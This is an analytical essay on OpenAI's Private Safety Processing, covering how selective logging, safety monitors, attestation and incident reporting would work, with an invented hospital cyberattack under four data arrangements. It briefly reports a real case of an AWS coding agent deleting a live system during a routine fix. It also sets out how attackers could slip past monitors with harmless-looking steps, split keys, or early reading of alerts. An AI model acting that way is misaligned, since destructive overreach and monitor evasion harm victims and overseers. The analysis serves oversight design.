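Suppose a drug company uses an OpenAI model under zero retention with PSP. It first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. When a researcher sends a request, OpenAI's classifiers check that request in isolation, as they do for other zero-retention customers.

According to Convective, which summarised OpenAI's implementation guide, the system saves a request and its answer only if a classifier refers them for a closer look or a sampling policy selects them. It encrypts the pair and writes it to the customer's storage with a 30-day expiry. The customer must set its storage rules so that nothing deletes the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

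This selection keeps the second copy of the company's text small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company sends 10,000 requests a day, classifiers refer 2% of them, and sampling adds another 1%. The company would then hold about 9,000 saved requests at any time, compared with 300,000 if the system saved everything.

Selection should work well against an attacker who keeps trying to get past the model's refusals, because many of the attempts would look suspicious enough to save. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then the company's most capable model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A monitor that detected the run of failures could step in before or soon after the first success.

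Selection works less well against attacks made of harmless-looking steps. If an attacker sends 100 requests that no classifier refers to the monitor, and the monitor needs at least five of them to recognise the plan, detection depends on the sampling rate.

| Share of ordinary requests sampled | Chance that the system saves at least five of the 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

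The real odds could be better. One saved request may contain most of a long task, because it usually includes the earlier turns. OpenAI could also sample more heavily from accounts that already look risky. Its announcement and documentation do not give the sampling rate.

Automated systems then review "related interactions" together, but OpenAI does not define "related". One of the risks it wants to catch is coordination across accounts. Detecting this is feasible if the accounts belong to one customer, but if they belong to several, the monitor would need some way to connect records in separate stores.

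The index might provide that connection. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the preview, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made the general point that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. If OpenAI's index holds only dates and storage locations, it reveals little, but it also can't link much. If it also holds scores or embeddings, it could link attacks across customers, but OpenAI would be keeping something derived from their text. A cautious customer should ask OpenAI what the index holds.

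### Who holds the text and the keys

In August OpenAI also described an option it was still developing, in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys.

An existing OpenAI product, Enterprise Key Management, shows how this can work. OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the data, and the customer manages a master key in its cloud account. In such arrangements, the master key encrypts the data key, so the provider's systems must send a request to the customer's key service to decrypt it before they can read the data. The customer can log each request and can refuse it.

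Convective reports a similar protection for records in the customer's own storage. When customer-managed keys are turned on, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records. The wording suggests that without these keys, the customer relies mainly on its storage permissions to keep people out.

OpenAI's documentation from late November describes a different arrangement, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". The documentation does not mention customer-held keys for this arrangement. The legal exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs if it has to, since people could not review them otherwise. Private Retention is therefore not equivalent to zero retention for a law firm worried about court orders.

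The customer may not get to choose between them, because OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after written notice.

| Arrangement | Where the saved text is | May OpenAI staff read it? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero retention with PSP | The customer's storage | No | The customer, if OpenAI approves |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI, by written notice |
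| Safety Retention | OpenAI | Yes, if classifiers flag it | OpenAI, by written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risk |

The legal exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse applies throughout. Private Retention is available for OpenAI's two main text services and the newer Decisions API, whereas zero retention also covers speech, embeddings and several image models.

### The signal, the full alert and the appeal

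When the monitor finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category of activity and how severe it is. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's announcement does not list the categories or the number of severity levels, but in the drug company's case OpenAI might see only "biological, high". It could not tell from that whether the alert came from a vaccine team, a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. The drug company's security staff could probably find out within a day by checking the saved records and asking the team concerned.

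OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action against the account, but its staff still do not get access to the text. Customers can choose to share the relevant material to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse. The announcement includes no deadline for a reply and no commitment to warn customers before a suspension.

Alerting both OpenAI and the customer lets OpenAI stop traffic from a stolen key even when nobody is on duty at the customer. It also means that a front company for hackers cannot suppress a warning by ignoring it, as it might under Anthropic's arrangement, though it would still receive the full alert. OpenAI has not explained whether it can withhold an alert from a customer it suspects.

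Gogia said that in this design the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert, whereas Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case itself. Gogia made this comparison in August, before Anthropic announced that customers could hold their own logs. Gogia also said that PSP is not a forensic record for the business and that OpenAI had never claimed it was.

Suppose the drug company's AI agent deletes a research database after 40 ordinary-looking requests. Because PSP stores data selectively, it may have saved none of them, and the company could explain the deletion only if its own software had logged the agent's work. In Gogia's view, zero retention shifts forensic work to the customer rather than eliminating it. It would be a serious mistake for a company to stop keeping its own logs because it had adopted PSP.

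### How a customer could check that nobody reads the text

Customers can check part of OpenAI's promise with their own storage and key logs, but these do not show what happens after the monitor opens a record. The monitor has to decrypt the text to read it, so the readable text is temporarily in the memory of a machine that OpenAI controls. An engineer or intruder who took over that machine might be able to copy the text.

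Confidential computing addresses this weakness. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This is meant to protect the data even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, adds that a separate attestation process controls access to the data.

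Remote attestation lets someone far away check which software an enclave is running. For a safety monitor, it could work like this:

1. The provider publishes the monitor's code, or lets an auditor inspect it, together with a fingerprint (a short string that changes if anyone alters the code).
2. When the monitor starts, the processor computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip.
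3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that enclave and to nothing else.
5. The monitor reads the records inside the enclave and sends out only the alert.

If the provider replaced the monitor with a version that saved copies for its staff, the fingerprint would change and the customer's key service would not release the key. The promise of no staff access would therefore depend much less on the provider's good behaviour.

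The short signal also limits how much a faulty or malicious monitor could leak. If there were eight categories and four severity levels, for example, an alert could take only 32 forms and so carry at most five bits. Leaking a 240-bit secret, about the size of an AWS secret key, would take at least 48 alerts, though the timing of alerts could carry a little more information. This limit holds only if the enclave can send nothing except the alert, which an auditor would have to check.

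Attestation proves which code is running, but not whether the code is good. If nobody outside the provider has read the code, a matching fingerprint shows only that the provider is running what it said it would run. Attestation also doesn't measure accuracy, so an attested monitor could still flag half of a laboratory's harmless work.

### What OpenAI says it uses

OpenAI's announcement of PSP mentions encryption and customer-controlled keys. Neither the announcement nor Convective's account of the implementation guide mentions confidential computing or remote attestation.

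The clearest sign of OpenAI's interest in encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation is a 2026 talk at the USENIX Security conference, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, discussed how these techniques could provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. But the abstract presents them as an open area of exploration and does not claim that PSP uses them. Until OpenAI states otherwise, customers should assume they have only its word for what happens inside its monitoring machines.

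Other companies have published more. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) names the AMD and NVIDIA confidential computing hardware behind the service and describes how the user's app verifies an attestation before connecting. Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group (2025) to review a comparable system, Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review.

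These systems protect users' data but were not built mainly to catch sophisticated attackers. Tinfoil, a small provider that runs AI models in attested enclaves, describes something closer to PSP in its *Security and Privacy FAQ*. It keeps violation flags and conversation identifiers from its chat service to enforce its rules, but that process does not retain conversation content. The FAQ is a vendor's description of its own product and doesn't show that the flags catch attacks spread over many conversations, but it suggests that a company can combine attestation with enforcement.

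Providers also have their own reason to invest in enclaves, because an enclave that hides prompts from the provider's staff could also hide the model's weights from a thief. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model on protected hardware, treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the model as two parts of the same problem.

### Why attestation is hard to run

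Tetali lists five difficulties with these designs: trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates. The abstract does not elaborate, but each would probably affect PSP.

Attestation lets a customer treat OpenAI's staff as hostile, but the customer has to trust the chip maker. NCC Group's outside review of Google's system took 100 days of work but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform on which the system relied. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing, warns that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the infrastructure for attestation does not work at scale. Breaking an enclave is still much harder than opening an unprotected log, but the claim that "nobody can read it" is too strong.

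Software updates are probably the most frequent problem, because each change to the monitor changes its fingerprint. If OpenAI updates the monitor the day after a new attack appears, a bank that reviews every version may take weeks to approve the update, and the old monitor would miss the attack in the meantime. The bank could instead accept any version that OpenAI signs, but then it would be trusting OpenAI again. A public log of every version would be a reasonable compromise, since OpenAI could update quickly and an improper version would leave permanent evidence.

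If the monitor crashes or begins flagging everyone, engineers would normally look at the inputs that caused the failure. In an enclave, they can't do this unless a customer shares an example. Each restriction that keeps staff from reading customers' text therefore also makes faults slower to diagnose.

Appeals would also need a way to verify the text a customer shares. A customer who disputes an alert can choose which text to share, so a dishonest one could substitute harmless text for the text that set it off. OpenAI could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each saved record, which would show whether the shared text was the original without revealing it beforehand. Neither the announcement nor Convective's account mentions such a check.

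### Enforcement on a signal that OpenAI cannot examine

Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, but that verifying it is difficult. Attestation could help verify privacy, but it can't help verify that the alerts are right, which is harder.

Normally a provider measures false alarms by having people read a sample of flagged requests. Under PSP, OpenAI's staff can read only what customers choose to send. Suppose OpenAI suspends 200 accounts, 50 of the customers appeal with evidence, and 40 of those turn out to be innocent. The share of mistaken suspensions could be anywhere from 20%, if the other 150 customers were all guilty, to 95%, if they were all innocent. OpenAI could not tell the true figure, because innocent customers may have stayed silent to avoid showing their confidential text, and customers who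 buy PSP are especially likely to do that.

A mistake can seriously disrupt a customer's work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work not obviously related to cybersecurity. When Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get the chance to review the action, but a task running through the API stops. Those safeguards are separate from PSP, but the warning shows that OpenAI expects false alarms, which may be most disruptive for the API customers PSP serves.

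A wrong signal could also have effects short of a suspension. The model refuses a broader range of hacking-related requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI has not connected these restrictions to PSP, but PSP alerts would be an obvious input. A security firm with several mistaken alerts might find the model less useful without knowing there was anything to appeal.

Missed attacks are even harder to study than false alarms because they may go unnoticed until a victim complains, whereas a false alarm at least annoys a customer. OpenAI would then have no logs of its own to search and would have to ask the customer who sent the requests, who may have no record of them either.

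OpenAI replies that customers can investigate alerts and enforcement decisions with information in their own systems, and can share it if they want to. It also says the signal is similar to the one its existing safety systems produce. Both points are fair, since a zero-retention customer already risks suspension based on classifier results that OpenAI can't recheck, and PSP at least gives that customer a full alert and some saved evidence. But this arrangement mostly helps innocent customers who are willing to share. It gives OpenAI no reliable way to learn from customers who stay silent or from attacks that nobody flagged.

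OpenAI can partly work around these limits by running known attacks through its own test accounts and counting how many the monitor catches, though this doesn't show how well it catches unknown attacks. It can also measure false alarms on customers with ordinary 30-day logs, where staff are allowed to read flagged text. Those results would be less reliable for hospitals and banks, whose work probably differs from that of other customers.

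A better source would be a verdict from the customer without the text. Customers could close each alert by choosing from a short list, such as "authorised work", "stolen key", "misuse by staff" or "unexplained". In the example above, if 120 of the 150 silent customers did this honestly, the uncertainty about the share of mistaken suspensions would fall from 75 percentage points to 15. Most customers have no reason to lie, but some would, so OpenAI should not lift a suspension on a verdict alone. Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom CBINEWS also quotes, expects designs like PSP to make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, depending on how providers implement them. Requiring those customers to choose one label per alert seems a small burden in return.

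Outside assessors could do more of this checking. OpenAI reports in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it has begun working with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If that work extends to PSP, the assessors could run planted attacks through it and publish the detection rate without seeing any customer's text.

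## One incident under four data arrangements

The following incident is invented. A developer at a European bank accidentally publishes code that contains the bank's API key, and an intruder copies the key. Over nine days the intruder uses it in forty sessions with an AI agent to break into a hospital's network. On the evening of day 9 the hospital's systems go down. The hospital cancels operations, turns ambulances away and needs two weeks to restore most of its systems.

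The intruder uses twelve sessions on days 1 to 3 to map the hospital's internet-facing systems, and fifteen on days 4 to 6 to write code that exploits a flaw in its remote-access software and to test passwords. The intruder then uses twelve sessions on days 7 and 8 to look for the hospital's backups, and does the damage in the final session, on day 9. The intruder tells the model that the work is an authorised security test. Each session has 50 requests, so the attack adds 2,000 to the 90,000 that the bank sends over the same nine days.

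Nobody at the hospital knows that the intruder used an AI model. On day 24, police seize a server the intruder had rented, find the bank's key on it, and tell the model provider.

In all four cases, the bank uses a highly capable model directly through the provider's API, and the provider checks each request individually. Only the data arrangement changes.

| | 30-day provider storage | Ordinary zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | Private Safety Processing (PSP) |
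| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone notice the pattern before day 9? | Yes, if the provider compares sessions | Only from usage figures or an unusual number of flags | Probably | Perhaps, depending on which requests the system saves |
| Who gets the alert? | The provider | The provider, if there is one | The bank, perhaps also Anthropic | The bank in full; OpenAI the category and severity |
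| Who could warn the hospital? | The provider | Almost nobody | The bank | The bank |
| Who can reconstruct the attack on day 24? | The provider | Perhaps the police | The bank | The bank, in part |
| When does the provider become "aware"? | Day 9 if staff had already read the sessions, otherwise day 24 | Day 24 | Day 24, unless the bank tells it sooner | Day 24, unless the bank tells it sooner; arguably earlier |
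| Could it file a useful report on time? | Yes | On time, with little explanation | Yes, if the bank helps | Partly, if the bank helps |

### Noticing the attack in time

Under 30-day storage, the provider has all the data it needs to spot the attack, but it still has to check. Anthropic held the records of its own models' break-ins for months before anyone searched them.

Under ordinary zero retention, the provider's best clue might be the size of the requests. An agent resends its growing history with each step, so its prompts are long. If the bank's ordinary prompts average 5,000 tokens and the intruder's average 100,000, the intruder accounts for about 2% of the requests but raises the bank's token count by 44%. The provider might notice the increase, or the bank might when the bill arrives. A bank that already runs long agent tasks would see a much smaller rise.

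Stored classifier scores could also help because nine days is long enough for weak evidence to add up. If the classifier flags 2% of the bank's own requests, it produces about 1,800 flags in nine days, and that number would vary by about 42 in either direction by chance. An intruder with a 20% flag rate adds 400 flags, which stands out, but one whose requests look as harmless as the bank's adds only 40, which is within the chance variation. Real banks' traffic also varies much more than chance would suggest, because teams do different work from week to week.

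EFS gives the monitor all forty sessions, but Anthropic has published no detection rate, so the table entry is "probably". Anthropic has not stated the length of the monitoring window either, but the length matters less here than it would with a patient attacker. With a seven-day window, the monitor would lose the earliest scanning sessions by day 9 but would still have the more revealing password tests and search for backups.

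The intruder could undo this advantage by reading the system's alerts, called Safety Cases, before the bank does. According to Pogorelec, customers can collect these alerts through an API, so the bank should check that an ordinary API key can't retrieve them.

With PSP, the outcome depends on how many requests the system saves. Suppose classifiers refer 2% of the intruder's requests and random sampling adds 1%. The system would then save only about 60 of the 2,000 requests, but these would come from roughly 31 of the 40 sessions. OpenAI has not published the rates, though its data controls documentation describes the same combination of flagged content and a sample of requests for the version in which OpenAI holds the text.

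Suppose the alert comes on day 6. Under 30-day storage, the provider's staff can read the hospital's name in the flagged sessions and phone the hospital. Under EFS and PSP, only the bank can do this, and only after one of its analysts opens the text, realises that the target is a hospital and decides to call an organisation the bank may have no relationship with. OpenAI could suspend the key on day 6, but it would not know whom to warn. Replacing or suspending the key may not save the hospital, because by then the intruder has working code and some passwords.

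### Reconstructing forty sessions

The bank's own logs, the obvious fallback under zero retention, would miss an attack made with a stolen key, even if they were complete. The bank's software records only what it sends, and the intruder calls the provider's API directly, so none of the forty sessions passes through that software.

EFS closes this gap because the provider's side writes the records, so anything sent with the bank's key, including the intruder's requests, should end up in the bank's storage. On day 24 the bank would have the complete text unless its own deletion rules had already removed it.

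PSP would recover more of the attack than just the requests it selects, because a request saved at turn 40 of a session usually includes the previous 39 turns. With 3% of requests saved at random, the records would cover about half of all the turns in the attack. The missing half would include the ends of most sessions, where the agent would be most likely to report what had worked. This estimate assumes that the intruder's software resends the full history with each request. If it trims or summarises long histories, as many agents do, the records would cover less.

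Under ordinary zero retention, the intruder may have the only full copy of the transcripts. Agent software often saves them on the machine where it runs, so the police might find them on the seized server. But a careful intruder would delete them, and investigators might not share them with the provider for months.

Under 30-day storage, the provider is in a good position, but on day 24 the text from day 1 has only about a week left, so somebody has to stop the deletion quickly. OpenAI's documentation allows it to keep its default logs beyond 30 days where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm, which should cover a hospital. Anthropic's reviewers can open only flagged conversations unless the customer asks in writing, so if no check had flagged the sessions, they might need a written request from the bank.

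### When the provider is "aware"

The deadlines in the Code of Practice start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider has five days to report a cyberattack, but would have two if the disruption to the hospital counted as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Five days seems the better reading because the hospital gets most of its systems back, though a provider that knew only of the outage would be wise to assume two.

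An alert on day 6 cannot start the reporting period, because the hospital has not yet been harmed. The outcomes under the four arrangements diverge on day 9. A provider whose staff had read the sessions would immediately connect them with the outage and owe its initial report by day 14. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider would learn of the connection from the police on day 24 and have until day 29 to report.

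Under EFS, when Anthropic's own systems run the monitor, they produce a finding that none of its staff may ever see. The Code does not settle whether that finding makes Anthropic "aware" of the incident. If a machine's finding counts as the company's knowledge, Anthropic would be aware on day 9, provided the finding connected the attack to the hospital. If awareness requires a person, it would begin when the bank or the police contacted Anthropic. Requiring a person fits the ordinary meaning of "aware" better, but it would let a provider postpone its duties by sending every finding elsewhere. A regulator interpreting the rule by its purpose would resist that reading.

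For PSP, the question is whether a vague warning is enough to trigger the deadlines, which also apply when a provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. On day 9, OpenAI might know that a bank's account had shown severe hacking activity and that a hospital somewhere had gone down. Hospitals suffer cyberattacks so often that this could easily be a coincidence, so it would not amount to reasonable suspicion. The case for reasonable suspicion would be stronger if OpenAI asked the bank about the alert and the bank named the hospital.

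All four providers could probably file an initial report on time, since it covers only what the provider knows. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider could name the model and the account, estimate the dates and volume, and describe the harm from news reports. The AI Office would learn that the intruder had used the model, but not whether the model had found the flaw in the hospital's software or only tidied up a script. Without that information, the later root cause analysis would be nearly empty.

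### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table below changes a single fact and keeps the rest.

| Changed fact | 30-day provider storage | Ordinary zero retention | EFS | PSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Provider has all the text | Perhaps on the intruder's server | Bank has all of it | Bank has about half |
| The customer is the attacker | Provider has all of it | Attacker, if anyone | Attacker, who can delete it | Attacker, who can delete it |
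| The attack uses five customers' keys | Provider has all of it | Perhaps on the intruder's server | Each customer has a fifth | Each customer has part of a fifth |
| The bank's own agent does it | Provider has all of it | Bank, if its software keeps logs | Bank has all of it | Bank has part, plus any logs of its own |
| The harm surfaces after 45 days | Gone, unless flagged | Perhaps on the intruder's server | Bank, if it keeps logs long enough | Gone, unless the bank copied it |

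If the customer is the attacker, 30-day storage is the best arrangement, because the customer can't tamper with the evidence. Under EFS, the front company receives the Safety Case and controls the storage. PSP at least gives OpenAI its own signal, so it can suspend the account. OpenAI also keeps an index of the saved records, as Convective reported, so it could tell if any disappeared from the customer's storage within 30 days. That would be good evidence of bad faith, but the text would still be lost.

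A provider could prevent such deletion by requiring customers to use locked storage. Amazon's file storage, for example, has a setting called Object Lock, which in its strictest mode stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date. This requirement would go further than OpenAI's existing ban on early deletion rules and would be a small burden for honest customers, except those who need to be able to erase personal data on request.

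Spreading the attack over five customers weakens every check that relies on one account. If the customers are all the size of the bank, each one's token count rises by about 9% instead of 44%. The intruder could also use each key for one stage of the attack, so that one customer's logs contain only scanning and another's only password tests. Under 30-day storage, the provider can compare all five customers' logs.

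PSP has an advantage over EFS here because OpenAI receives all five signals, but the advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose OpenAI has 5,000 such customers and each has a 1% chance of a false hacking alert in any nine days. OpenAI would expect about 50 false alerts in that time, give or take seven, so five more would not stand out. To link the accounts, OpenAI would need a more specific signal or the text.

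The investigation would also need all five customers to cooperate. If each has an 80% chance of handing over its records within the five days, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is about one in three. The investigation would be easier if the intruder also used consumer accounts, because OpenAI's zero-retention terms have never covered the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, as The Next Web pointed out.

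Now suppose there is no intruder. The hospital is a client of the bank, and the bank asks its agent to collect some payment records from the hospital's system. The system denies access, so the agent finds a flaw, gets in and, over nine days, damages a database that the hospital needs. This is plausible given an incident of December 2025, described in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), in which an AWS coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

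Ordinary zero retention does much better in this version than in the theft. The bank's own software sent every request, so if the bank logs its agents, it has the prompts, answers and tool results, though probably not the model's full reasoning. But somebody has to look at the logs, and people tend to check agents less carefully as they come to rely on them, according to Bollinger and colleagues. PSP may do worse here than in the theft, because an agent working through a payments task gives a misuse classifier little reason to refer its requests. The bank would also be less willing to tell anyone, since it would be reporting its own mistake.

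If the harm surfaces on day 54, 45 days after the last session, a provider with 30-day storage has no more text than one with ordinary zero retention, unless a check had flagged some of it. PSP's records also expire after 30 days. Only EFS could still produce all forty sessions, and only if the bank had chosen to keep its logs for at least 54 days. Under any arrangement that stores text, an alert on day 6 would let whoever received it preserve the records before they expired. Early detection is therefore more valuable when harm takes longer to surface.

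### Finding out without the provider's logs

News reports would reach the provider by day 10, but they would describe a hospital outage without mentioning an AI model. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also requires the hospital to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Neither document would mention the model, because the hospital does not know about it. Police can connect the attack to the model, as they do here on day 24, but only if they find the intruder's equipment, which in many hospital attacks they never do.

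Complaints from people affected by the attack would have the same weakness. The hospital has no reason to write to an AI company. The bank might complain about an unexplained bill, which could be the earliest outside warning under ordinary zero retention, but the complaint would arrive after the end of the month and would be about the charges.

Investigators can also look for public traces. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and listed 12 kinds of trace that could reveal AI systems operating outside human control, rating each for feasibility and value. Several are relevant to the hospital.

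- Leaked keys in public code are highly feasible to find. Someone who scanned public repositories could have found the bank's key before the intruder used it, which would have prevented this attack from starting.
- Transcripts that users post online are among their best sources, and have already documented hundreds of incidents of troubling AI behaviour. An intruder would not post any. In the version with the bank's own agent, a puzzled employee might.
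- Connections to AI providers' servers are visible in network traffic. If the intruder had installed the agent on a hospital computer, the hospital's firewall records could have identified the provider on day 10. Here the agent ran on a rented server, so they would show nothing useful.
- Activity at a pace no person could sustain has low value as evidence, because it is easy to imitate.

Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that providers' internal API logs are among the most revealing evidence. Their methods were untested when the paper came out in June 2026. Of these methods, the public search for leaked keys would have helped most with the theft, and it requires no theory of AI behaviour.

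The two victims' records would fill in much of the rest. The hospital's logs would show which commands ran on its machines and when. The bank could compare the provider's list of requests with its own and identify the 2,000 it never sent. If the times of those requests matched the times in the hospital's logs, investigators could show that the model was in use during the break-in, but they would still not know what it did.

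### Whether the bank has to tell the provider

Four of the six rows in the first table depend on what the bank does under EFS or PSP, and the law does little to make the bank cooperate. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to inform the system's provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. A bank's general assistant would usually not count as high-risk, and the system's provider may not be the company that made the model. EU financial rules require banks to report major IT incidents to their supervisor, not to an AI company.

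The contracts don't ensure that the provider learns of the incident either. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their users' conduct and for any reporting that the law requires, but this does not oblige them to report to OpenAI. Under EFS, the bank decides what to do with a Safety Case. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement welcomed having control over what happens after the system detects something.

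The bank also has good reasons to say little, since it published its own key and the hospital may sue. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), but this applies only to signatories' own reports. It doesn't protect the bank, and a cautious lawyer would advise the bank to wait.

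Under the Code, the deadline doesn't start until the provider knows about the incident, so the provider doesn't miss it if the bank stays silent. If the bank identified the hospital on day 10 and told Anthropic on day 11, the initial report would be due on day 16. If the bank said nothing, the report would be due on day 29. The provider therefore has little incentive to insist on early notice, even though the AI Office would get the report almost two weeks later without it.

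A provider could solve this with one contract term. A customer that confirms a link between its account and serious harm would have to tell the provider within, say, 24 hours and stop deleting the relevant records. The customer would identify the account, the dates and the type of harm, but share no prompts. This seems a modest condition for access to the most capable models.

### Logs that the customer keeps and produces on request

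In a stronger version, the customer would keep the complete text and produce it when an investigator has good reason to ask. Governments face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules without exposing their models, data and code. One option it discusses is for AI chips to log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. It treats storing sensitive data for later checks as a separate implementation problem.

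Applied to the bank, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. When the model returns an answer, the provider combines the prompt, the answer and a random number, and computes a fingerprint of the result.
2. The provider keeps the fingerprint, the time and the account number. The text and the random number go to the bank's storage.
3. After an incident, an investigator asks for the records of a certain account between certain dates.
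4. The bank produces them, and the investigator recomputes the fingerprints.
5. A fingerprint that does not match reveals altered text. A fingerprint without any text reveals a missing record.

The random number stops the provider from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against the fingerprint. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for the bank's 10,000 requests a day would take up less than 10 megabytes a month, so the provider could keep them for years.

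This would give investigators in the hospital case everything that 30-day provider storage gives them on day 24. If the contract set a longer period, it would also give them more after 45 days. Customers may accept a longer period more readily when they hold the text themselves, although a law firm would still be creating a file that its opponents could demand.

Someone would need the authority to request the records from the bank. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the model's provider, but the bank, not the provider, would have the text. The provider's contract with the bank would therefore have to give the provider a right to the records. To protect the bank's other secrets, a neutral inspector or an automated system could search the records for the hospital's name and network addresses and hand over only the sessions that matched.

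The hardest case is a customer that refuses to share its records. Baker and colleagues note that, as in nuclear non-proliferation, a party's refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation. That inference seems right for a suspected front company, and a provider could at least end the company's access. But it would be unfair to a law firm that refused because the records contained a client's privileged advice. The firm should have the chance to let an independent lawyer check the records before its refusal counts against it.

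Keeping logs for inspection does not help detect an attack, because investigators have to suspect the bank's account before they know which records to request. In the invented case, they suspect it only because the police happened to seize a server. Without the seizure, the bank might never look at its records, even if they showed the whole attack on the hospital.
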